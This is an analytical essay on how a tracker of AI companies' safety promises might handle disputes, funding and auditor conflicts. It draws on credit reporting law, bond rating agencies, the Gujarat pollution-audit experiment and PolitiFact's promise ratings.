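eBay's ratings are informative mostly because sellers do the same kind of thing many times. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimates that about 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with over 95% likelihood. An AI company may well have made 25 promises, but they are promises to do different things, some much harder than others. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, while pausing a profitable model could cost billions of dollars, so keeping a promise to publish is very weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause.

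Unlike most readers of an AI tracker, eBay's buyers are choosing a supplier with their own money at risk, and they can switch to another seller in seconds. eBay can also push a bad seller down the search results, while the tracker has no control over sales. Governments and large corporate customers come closest to having eBay's influence, because they could consult the record before signing a contract.

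A few AI promises do come due several times a year, such as promises to test each major model before release or to publish its safety report on the day of release. A beta score could work reasonably well for these if the tracker calculates it separately for each kind of promise. A pledge to pause a dangerous model may come due only once, if ever, so the tracker should leave it out of any score and show it separately.

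## Consumer credit reports and the right to dispute them

Americans can't opt out of credit reporting the way a seller can leave a marketplace whose ratings they dislike, so Congress gave them legal rights over what their files contain, including the right to dispute an entry. These rights look strong as written, but credit bureaus have often been accused of ignoring them. That should worry anyone running a tracker that offers companies a right of reply.

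### Who supplies the data and who buys it

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. Banks, credit card companies and debt collectors, which the law calls furnishers, send them information about people's accounts, such as balances and late payments. The bureaus compile the information into credit reports and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers, who use them to decide whom to accept and on what terms.

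Credit bureaus sell their reports to lenders, not to the people the reports describe. A lender wants reports that predict repayment well across thousands of applicants. One late payment recorded by mistake hardly affects that, though it may lead a lender to refuse the person a mortgage. Bureaus therefore have little commercial reason to spend money investigating one person's complaint. Bond rating agencies have a different problem, because the companies they rate pay them.

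### What the law requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires bureaus to use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". A bureau that follows such procedures can therefore publish an error without breaking this rule. Maneesha Mithal, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that bureaus can't guarantee complete accuracy.

People can check for errors by getting a free report from each national bureau every year. A lender or employer who turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and explain that they can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute anything inaccurate in it. Without this rule, many people would never learn that they had lost a loan because of an error.

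Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a credit bureau that receives a dispute must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" free of charge. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, lists the main deadlines in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), which began its lawsuit against Experian.

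| What the bureau must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send the dispute to the furnisher, with all relevant information | 5 business days after receiving it |
| Finish the reinvestigation | 30 days after receiving it, unless extended |
| Send the consumer the results in writing | 5 business days after finishing |
| Tell the consumer if it puts a deleted item back | 5 business days after doing so |

The bureau must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. The consumer doesn't have to prove that a debt is false, because the bureau must delete the entry if the lender can't confirm it. This is fair because the lender usually has the loan documents, and a consumer can't easily prove that they never borrowed money.

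People who lose a dispute can add a short statement to their file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the person write it. Later reports must include the statement or an accurate summary. A bureau may drop a frivolous dispute, but it has to tell the consumer why.

Furnishers have duties too. They mustn't report information they know is wrong, they must correct their own mistakes, and they must investigate disputes that bureaus forward to them.

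Bureaus also generally have to leave out negative items after seven years, or ten for bankruptcies. These limits don't apply to criminal convictions, or to reports for some large transactions, such as loans of $150,000 or more.

### How often the reports are wrong

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study that the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. Its researchers recruited 1,001 randomly selected consumers, who checked 2,968 credit reports with trained helpers for errors that could affect their credit. Anyone who found one was encouraged to dispute it. The researchers then obtained new reports and, where something had changed, a new credit score.

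According to Mithal, 262 participants (26%) disputed at least one item, and 206 of them (21% of all participants) got something changed. Credit scores also changed for 129 people (13%). About 5% of participants had an error that had probably made borrowing more expensive. The FTC reported that only one person in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

The industry preferred to count reports instead of people. According to a presentation on the Utah Legislature's website, the same study found 97.8% of credit reports to be "materially accurate". Both figures are right, because the other 2.2% is about 65 reports, which belonged to roughly 50 people, or 5% of the participants. A tracker could likewise make its accuracy sound better by counting entries instead of companies. If it had 30 entries for each company and got 2.2% of them wrong at random, about half of the companies would have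 at least one wrong entry.

The study counted any change to a report as an error, but a bureau must also delete a correct item if the lender can't verify it, so some of the items it counted were probably correct. It may have missed other errors, since 56 people disputed an item and got nothing changed, and some of them may have been right. In a follow-up study, most people with unresolved disputes still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong, according to the trade publication insideARM, though that doesn't prove they were right. The study probably also missed errors in people's favour, since nobody has much reason to dispute those.

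Few people dispute their credit reports without help. PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, an industry press release, cites a CFPB finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file disputes. That rate and the study's 26% may cover different lengths of time, but the gap is so wide that a lack of disputes is weak evidence of accuracy. A tracker shouldn't assume that an entry is right because the company never challenged it.

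### How a dispute becomes a formality

When someone disputes an item on their credit report, the bureau usually sends a one-page electronic form to the furnisher, the company that supplied the information. A three-digit code gives the reason for the dispute, sometimes with a short description and attached documents. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code meaning that the item is accurate or that the bureau should change or delete it. They typically have no other communication about the dispute, so the furnisher decides whether its own information was right.

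In its January 2025 lawsuit, the CFPB alleged that Experian routinely accepted these replies even when it had good reason to doubt them. In some cases the consumer had sent proof of a settlement, or Experian's own files showed a bankruptcy that wiped out the debt. Other replies made no sense, such as one that dated the first missed payment a month after the consumer had paid off the loan. The CFPB said Experian could have checked inexpensive sources such as court records, or asked the furnisher a question.

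The CFPB also alleged that Experian lost information when passing disputes to furnishers. A person who had settled a debt for less than the full amount could not choose "settled" on Experian's website. They had to choose "Account paid in full", which Experian turned into a code for a dispute about the account's status, although a code for settled accounts existed. Some of Experian's letters to consumers were also unclear, giving the outcome as "Processed" and explaining that the item "was either updated or deleted".

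Even when a dispute succeeds, the correction might not last. According to the CFPB, Experian's checks stopped only the original furnisher from reporting a deleted debt again. If the furnisher sold the debt to a collector, the same error could reappear under the collector's name.

Experian has called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. In its statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Sues Experian, Alleging Improper Investigations of Consumer Complaints*, it also complained that the CFPB had sued without replying to its messages. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims as too old but let the CFPB amend them. The main claim, that Experian relies too heavily on furnishers, went ahead. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in the latest summary on the CFPB's website, so the claims remain allegations.

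In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California said that a consumer who sues over a dispute has to show that the report was inaccurate, but the CFPB doesn't, because its job is to enforce the rules in general. Critics of a tracker could similarly show that it had handled a company's dispute badly without first proving its verdict wrong.

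The number of disputes makes careful investigation expensive. Experian typically handles more than a million a month. ProPublica (2026) reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or one every 32 seconds in a 2,000-hour working year. Software presumably dealt with many of these items, and TransUnion says it has since added staff.

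ProPublica describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. Two disputes with the bureaus failed. When she complained to the CFPB, all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. She then sent TransUnion a letter from the loan's account manager saying that she wasn't responsible, and TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026. ProPublica later reported that TransUnion settled shortly after the story appeared. Equifax and Experian deny her claims in court.

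### What happened when the regulator pulled back

The CFPB also forwards complaints to companies and publishes data on how they respond. Its new leadership under President Trump sharply cut back the agency's work from February 2025, and ProPublica used the complaint data to see what the credit bureaus did next. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024, usually by changing something on the report, but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax's rate showed no similar drop. Days before Trump took office, Equifax had agreed to pay $15 million and to follow legally binding requirements on how it handles disputes for five years.

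The bureaus say, with some justification, that many complaints are illegitimate, especially those from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative items even when the items are accurate. The CFPB reports receiving more than 150,000 credit reporting complaints in 2019 and more than five million in 2025, and it blames credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools for part of the increase. It also reports that the three bureaus together resolved more complaints with a correction or similar relief in 2025 (2.1 million) than in 2024 (1.3 million), though they didn't all define relief in the same way.

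That total doesn't explain Experian's figures. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that both the number and the percentage of complaints Experian resolved with relief had fallen, so the growth in the total must have come from the other two bureaus. A surge in bad complaints also can't easily explain why Experian's rate fell sharply while Equifax's held up, since people can complain about several bureaus in one session. The likeliest explanation is that legal pressure mattered, although Equifax's agreement didn't specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB.

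Earlier figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The three bureaus' combined relief rate fell from 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *New Government Report* (2022). The rate rose again after the CFPB published a critical report and new guidance in 2022.

The CFPB's report also casts doubt on the bureaus' own records. About 90% of the people complaining about inaccurate information said they had already disputed it. By 2024, Experian's records agreed with them about that often, but Equifax confirmed only about 37% of these earlier disputes and TransUnion about 30%. Only Equifax reported finding any furnisher errors in its first investigations. The other two bureaus probably weren't recording furnishers' mistakes, since it is hard to believe there were none. That would make it difficult to learn which furnishers to distrust.

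In 2026 the CFPB made it harder to file complaints and moved to publish less about them. It now tells consumers to dispute an error with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days before complaining to the CFPB, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. In August it said it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of what happened, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Federal judges have resisted part of the administration's wider effort to cut back the agency, and in September another judge ruled that its attempt to halt the CFPB's funding had been unlawful (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

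### Why the deletion rule doesn't suit AI companies

Credit reporting law favours consumers because they have little power and somebody else has the documents. An AI company in a tracker's records, by contrast, has lawyers, a press office and most of the evidence, while the tracker may be one person with a website. If the tracker had to delete whatever it couldn't verify, the company could clear its record by refusing to cooperate.

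The earlier model shows how much damage this could do. Suppose a tracker deletes a "broken" verdict whenever the company disputes it and the tracker can't verify it again without the company's help. Let u be the share of correct "broken" verdicts that would disappear. Suppose also that the rule removes every false one, so that q is zero. The record then deters a breach when:

p(1 − u)L > g

In the starting case, where p = 0.6, L = 40 and g = 10, the left side is 24(1 − u). Without the rule it was 20. So the rule helps a little if u is below one-sixth, because it removes false verdicts. But once u passes about 0.58, the record no longer deters anything. The company has some control over u, since it can take down web pages, tell its staff not to talk to the tracker and refuse to confirm leaked documents. The tracker can limit this control by saving copies of everything it relies on.

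Whoever has the evidence should bear the consequences of not producing it. That is the reason for the deletion rule, which removes an unproven debt from a credit report, and it still holds for AI companies. Marking every unproven promise as broken would go too far, but the people running the tracker can keep the entry as "cannot be determined" and say what evidence they asked for and whether the company refused.

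If a third party, such as a watchdog or an anonymous source, accuses a company of breaking a promise but can't support the accusation when the company disputes it, the tracker should delete the accusation. The promise should stay on the record.

Expiry is also a poor fit for AI companies. Seven years is a reasonable limit for a person who missed some payments and has since recovered. But the same limit would start removing breaches of the 2023 White House commitments as early as 2030, when they might still help a government decide whether to trust a new promise from the same company. Even the credit reporting law drops its time limits for some transactions of $150,000 or more, and decisions about AI companies can involve far larger sums. An expiry rule would be fairer for individual employees named in an entry, who may have moved on and have much less power than the company.

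### The rules worth keeping

The most important rule to keep is the duty to reinvestigate, provided someone other than the original accuser does it. A company gains very little from disputing a verdict if the tracker only asks the person who wrote it whether they still agree. The reviewer should see everything the company sent, not a summary of it, and the tracker should explain what it checked. The U.S. Code (2017) already requires credit bureaus to describe their procedure to consumers who ask.

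Both the tracker and the company should also face deadlines. Without them, a possible mistake can stay public for a year while the tracker considers a dispute, and a company can delay an unwelcome verdict indefinitely. The tracker also needs a way to reject repeated disputes that contain nothing new, especially now that AI tools can write them in seconds. It should explain each rejection, because the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the credit bureaus' filters for suspicious complaints had also caught legitimate ones.

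A tracker can easily adopt the consumer's statement by publishing a company's reply beside the verdict, even if the tracker disagrees with the reply. But a published reply doesn't replace an investigation, and readers may mistake it for a sign that the tracker investigated the dispute.

The rule on deleted items matters because trackers borrow from one another. Suppose a tracker withdraws a false claim that another group has already copied. The tracker could later find the claim in that group's report and mistake it for new evidence. To prevent this, it should keep a list of the claims it has withdrawn and tell anyone it knows has copied them.

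A government or large customer that turned down an AI company partly because of a tracker's entry could also send the company a notice identifying the entry, much as lenders notify rejected applicants. The company could then try to correct a mistake that was losing it business. If the tracker also learned of these decisions, it would have direct evidence that somebody was acting on its record, which AI trackers mostly lack.

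Writing these rules down will not be enough to make them work. Credit bureaus have had legal duties since 1970 and still seem to do much less when nobody enforces those duties, and no regulator supervises AI trackers. A tracker should therefore publish how many disputes it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how often it changes a verdict. It should also have outsiders recheck a random sample of entries, much as the FTC's researchers did with credit reports. The sample should include both "kept" and "broken" verdicts.

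## Who pays the assessor in bond ratings and pollution audits

Bond rating agencies, unlike credit bureaus, charge the companies they assess. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, until a group of economists tested another arrangement. Each AI company that signed the September accord has also agreed to hire its own outside auditor by the end of December.

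### How bond ratings work

A bond rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA down to D, for default, and BBB or better counts as investment grade. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, says that by some accounts Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings. Some pension funds may buy only investment-grade bonds, and the capital that banks and insurers must hold depends on the ratings of what they own. A small change in a rating can therefore change who buys a bond and how much interest the borrower pays.

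Rating agencies originally charged investors, but investors could pass a rating on to people who hadn't paid, and cheap photocopying made this easier. In the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, report that in 2008 S&P charged up to 0.0425% of a bond's value for most corporate deals, with a minimum of $67,500. For a $500 million bond, the fee would be up to $212,500. AI trackers have the same difficulty as the early agencies because anyone can read a public record for free, so someone other than the readers has to pay for it.

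Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years many bonds had one rating paid for by the issuer and another paid for by investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees.

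Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, and it interprets the higher ratings as better informed. That is plausible, because agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays for the rating. S&P may also have worked harder on bonds that brought in higher fees. But better information should lower some ratings and raise others, so an average increase that appears only where the stakes were high still looks suspicious. Charging issuers could easily have both improved the agencies' information and biased their ratings.

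### Shopping for a rating

An issuer that can choose among agencies may ask several for an opinion and use only the highest rating. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale. One agency's rating is right on average, but the higher of two is on average about 0.56 steps too high, and the highest of three about 0.85.

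Issuers of ordinary American corporate bonds can't easily shop for ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Shopping is easier with securities built from pools of mortgages. Agencies can't rate these from public accounts, so an issuer can avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information.

Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later lost much of their value. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* blames the agencies' drive for market share and pressure from investment banks. It also blames inaccurate models, which changing who paid the agencies wouldn't have fixed, and too few resources.

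Competition lets customers leave an assessor that does poor work, but the customers here are issuers, who may prefer a lenient agency to an accurate one. Becker and Milbourn studied Fitch's expansion in corporate bonds, where its share of ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative about risk. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

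Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else about the industries it entered could explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and rejected them, but Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) raised the question again in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. If the finding is right and AI companies choose their own auditors, a dozen competing auditors could be worse than two or three.

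### The agencies' defence

Rating agencies reply that an inaccurate agency would soon lose its customers. S&P told an analyst in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". Becker and Milbourn accept that reputation helps, but think competition weakened its effect by reducing the future profits from a good name. Investors also learn slowly whether a rating was right, because many bonds mature ten or even twenty years after agencies first rate them. A pledge to pause a dangerous AI model may also go untested for years, so an assessor who judged it too kindly might not suffer for a long time.

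The agencies' defenders also point out that investors have their own interests, since a fund that already owns a bond would like it to have a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that clients' positions are likely to bias investor-paid ratings too, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that ending issuers' payments would not be enough to make ratings accurate. The think tank PPI adds that even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a fair defence of how the agencies ranked the securities, but all the ratings could still have been too high.

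This defence shows that charging investors doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't make issuer fees harmless. Nearly all issuers want higher ratings, whereas investors disagree, since a buyer would prefer the seller's bond to look risky.

### Analysts who change sides

An analyst may also hope to work for a company they rate. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated mortgage and similar securities issued between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later changed each rating.

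An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues was 78% more likely to get one of these jobs. The chance of being hired also seems to have made analysts work harder. But an analyst who rated a particular bank's deal generously was more likely to get a job at that bank. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) similarly found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, and found no sign that they inflated anyone else's.

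Kempf concludes that barring analysts from joining companies they have recently rated would do less harm than barring them from joining any bank, because the broader ban would remove a reason to do good work.

### What changed after 2008

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which the rating agencies had to charge for ratings upfront, so an agency could get paid even if the issuer disliked its opinion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate. It also required agencies to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, when an analyst took a job at a company that analyst had helped to rate, and to review the analyst's past work. Early disclosures covered 129 analysts who had left since January 2006, according to The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies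 Go Easy*.

These reforms made conflicts more visible and removed some of the worst incentives, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of third-party auditors' incentives and wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed those incentives.

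### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. The original rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

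But each plant hired its own auditor, and the regulator rarely checked the work. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would have cost most of them. The researchers infer that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, according to an evaluation summary by J-PAL, the research centre the economists belong to. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts.

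| Part | How it worked | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor it was given | Dismissing an auditor for a bad report |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat fee that covered the readings and a modest profit | Bargaining over the result, or underbidding and skipping the work |
| Back-checks | An independent agency repeated a random sample of readings without notice, with a known chance of 20% | Inventing readings |
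| Pay for accuracy | From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks | Careless or biased readings |

To learn how accurate the old system was, the researchers also had the agency repeat readings at some of the other plants. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Changing auditors' incentives was therefore much more useful than relying on their certification or reputation.

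About six months after the last audit visit, an independent survey measured pollution at all the plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate reports might have had much less effect if nobody had been ready to act on them.

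The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that pay for accuracy helped on its own. A simple calculation shows why the parts probably reinforce one another. Let v be the future business an auditor keeps by falsifying a report, b the chance of a back-check, and D what the auditor loses if a back-check exposes the lie. Honesty pays when:

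bD > v

If b is 0.2, the penalty must be more than five times v, the value of the business. Random assignment reduces v to almost nothing, so a small penalty is enough. If nobody checks, b is zero and even a huge penalty has no effect, which may be why Gujarat's strict rules had failed.

In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither the auditors nor its own officials can choose who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed fee for their audits. Companies can therefore fund their own assessments as long as they don't choose the assessor or negotiate the fee.

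### Auditors of AI companies

The auditors that AI companies are due to hire this month would be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors were before the experiment. It would be better for the six signatories to pay into a common fund that assigns auditors and pays them a fixed fee, and for a second team to recheck a sample of the auditors' findings.

Gujarat's method would need some changes. There are only six companies and few people able to audit them, so the fund would have to exclude auditors with close ties to a company before drawing from those left. Paying auditors for accuracy also requires a correct answer to compare their findings with. A second team can establish whether a company ran a test before releasing a model, but two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough. The bonus should therefore depend only on factual findings.

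### How a tracker could be captured

A tracker that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on donors who have a stake in its verdicts. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could lose money if the tracker embarrasses that company, and might gain if it embarrasses a rival. A donor who funds campaigns against AI companies is biased against them, as is a tracker that campaigns itself, like the Future of Life Institute. A sympathetic tracker misses real breaches and a hostile one makes false accusations, and both errors weaken deterrence in the earlier model.

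The tracker should publish how much each donor gives and what stakes in AI companies that donor has disclosed. Multi-year grants that donors can't withdraw over a verdict would give the tracker more freedom. Having donors with conflicting interests also helps, because ten donors who all hold shares in the same company are hardly better than one.

The evidence from Moody's suggests that a tracker shouldn't ban its staff from ever taking jobs at AI companies, since good researchers might then refuse to join it. It could bar them from judging a company while they are discussing a job there, and recheck their recent verdicts on that company if they take the job. Staff who come from an AI company need a similar rule because, although they often know where to find the evidence, they may still own shares in the company or have left on bad terms.

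Dependence on access may be harder to avoid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that companies currently decide, release by release, whether outsiders can examine their models, and do so under non-disclosure agreements, so they can easily retaliate against a critical tester. A tracker should base its verdicts on public evidence where it can, label verdicts that rely on private access, publish the terms of that access, and never let the company veto a verdict.

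A legal right of access would help more. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require leading AI developers to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving such evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their commitments.

Reviewers may also have taken public positions on the companies they judge. A tracker doesn't need to exclude them, but it should publish their relevant statements and have people with different views score the same evidence separately. If their verdicts regularly split according to their views, the question probably leaves too much to judgment and needs narrower wording.

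### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own assessor, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. Specifying this could help trackers a great deal by making vague promises testable, but it could also give companies a weaker standard to cite when they break a stricter promise.

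SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, but the SEC supervises it, and public members outnumber industry members on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a concern that even the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

SAFA would copy the industry funding without the supervisor. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the idea. The three companies also disagreed about the government's role. 金融界's *AI三巨头7月起密谈组建标准机构，阿莫代伊“控速论“实为机构化进程铺路？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted to proceed without the government, Anthropic's Amodei wanted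 it involved, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred industry funding with federal supervision.

There is a reasonable case for going ahead anyway. The companies have the models and much of the expertise, and they could agree on standards before Congress passes a law. Some members of the working group also think the government's testing centre lacks the resources for the job. And each company has a reason to want strict rules for the other two, so standards might fall less than if each company wrote its own.

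Critics doubt that such a body could make a company act against its own interests. The companies haven't said what enforcement powers it would have. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. Competitors, especially those that release their models openly, worry that SAFA's standards could shut them out. 李 quotes someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, as saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

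The names under discussion show how few independent experts there are. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. The working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. Either could be a good adviser, but if Barnes accepted, she would be advising a body set up by companies whose safety frameworks METR records. METR would need to disclose the tie and keep her out of decisions about those entries.

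The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that industry should fund shared testing tools but not the writing of standards. Keeping industry money out of standards seems right, because a company that helps define "safe" can make every later audit easier to pass. For audits, Gujarat's experience suggests that industry money is acceptable if it goes through a common fund. The greater danger is that SAFA will publish a list of accredited auditors and let each company pick one, since certification did not make Gujarat's auditors reliable.

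## How PolitiFact and other fact-checkers judge promises

Politicians don't pay or choose the fact-checkers who judge them, so fact-checkers avoid the main conflict of interest in bond ratings. But they have to decide for themselves which promises to track and what counts as keeping one, and both decisions can change how a politician's record looks.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site owned by the nonprofit Poynter Institute, has tracked presidents' campaign promises since 2009. It quotes a promise, collects evidence and publishes a verdict, much as a tracker of AI companies would.

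### What gets onto the list

PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* defines a promise as "a prospective statement of an action or outcome that is verifiable". Reporters search speeches, interviews, position papers and campaign websites for such statements, and list the source of each one. For Donald Trump's second term, PolitiFact included only promises he made himself during the campaign (Jacobson, 2025, *PolitiFact kicks off the MAGA-Meter to track Donald Trump’s promises*).

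PolitiFact adds no promises to its list after the election. In the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025), Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, cites Greenland and the Panama Canal as examples of topics left off the list because Trump began talking about them only after winning. This rule stops presidents from improving their record with easy new promises, but it also means the list goes out of date quickly. Joe Biden's list had many promises about COVID-19 and none about inflation, which was barely an issue in 2020.

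AI companies keep making new promises, so a tracker can't close its list on a set date. It can get much the same protection against cherry-picking by publishing its criteria for inclusion and adding each promise before anyone knows the outcome.

### How PolitiFact reaches a rating

Each promise starts as "Not Yet Rated" and then moves to "In the Works" or "Stalled". By the end of the president's time in office, PolitiFact gives it one of three final ratings: "Promise Kept", "Compromise" or "Promise Broken". "Compromise" means the president achieved much less than promised, but still something significant that fits the original goal.

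PolitiFact has no final rating that means "cannot be determined". It rarely needs one because laws, budgets and executive orders are public. A tracker that used the same scale for AI companies would have to guess whether a company had secured its model weights.

The line between "kept" and "compromise" isn't entirely clear either. The *Principles* allow "Promise Kept" when a promise is "mostly or completely fulfilled", but PolitiFact wrote in a review of Biden's first year that only full enactment qualifies. A president who delivered 90% of a promise would get a different rating under each rule.

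When PolitiFact checks an ordinary political statement, a reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an editor. Two more editors then join them to discuss whether the statement can be read another way and how PolitiFact rated similar statements. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. PolitiFact does not say whether it also uses this procedure for promises.

Checking past decisions helps the editors treat politicians consistently. But they talk before they vote, so a unanimous vote isn't three independent judgments. A tracker could have its reviewers write down their verdicts before the discussion, which would take a few minutes and let it measure inter-rater agreement.

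PolitiFact's rules on corrections are stricter than most. If an error changes a rating, PolitiFact puts a correction at the top of the article, saves the old version and links to it. It notes smaller factual errors at the bottom and fixes typos without comment. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), the three editors meet again after a significant mistake. PolitiFact can also change a rating because of later events, so a kept promise becomes a broken one if the president reverses course.

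### The results so far

The table gives PolitiFact's final figures for three presidencies, taken from its *Obameter*, *Trump’s term ends with half of his campaign promises unachieved* (Greenberg, 2021), and *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (Jacobson and Putterman, 2025).

| President | Promises tracked | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama (two terms) | 533 | 255 | 146 | 125 | 48% |
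| Donald Trump (first term) | 102 | 25 | 23 | 54 | 25% |
| Joe Biden | 99 | 33 | 32 | 34 | 33% |

Obama's three totals add up to 526, seven fewer than the number of promises tracked. Jacobson and Putterman also give slightly different figures for Trump's first term, about 24 kept and 55 broken. These gaps hardly affect the percentages, but a tracker should account for every entry it opens. Otherwise readers can't tell whether it removed a duplicate or dropped an awkward case.

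For Trump's second term, PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* tracks 75 promises. On 11 August 2026 it listed 15 as kept, 3 as compromises, 3 as broken, 32 as in the works and 22 as stalled. Trump had kept 20% of all the promises, or 71% of those with a final rating. Neither percentage is very informative halfway through a term, because the easiest promises tend to be resolved first.

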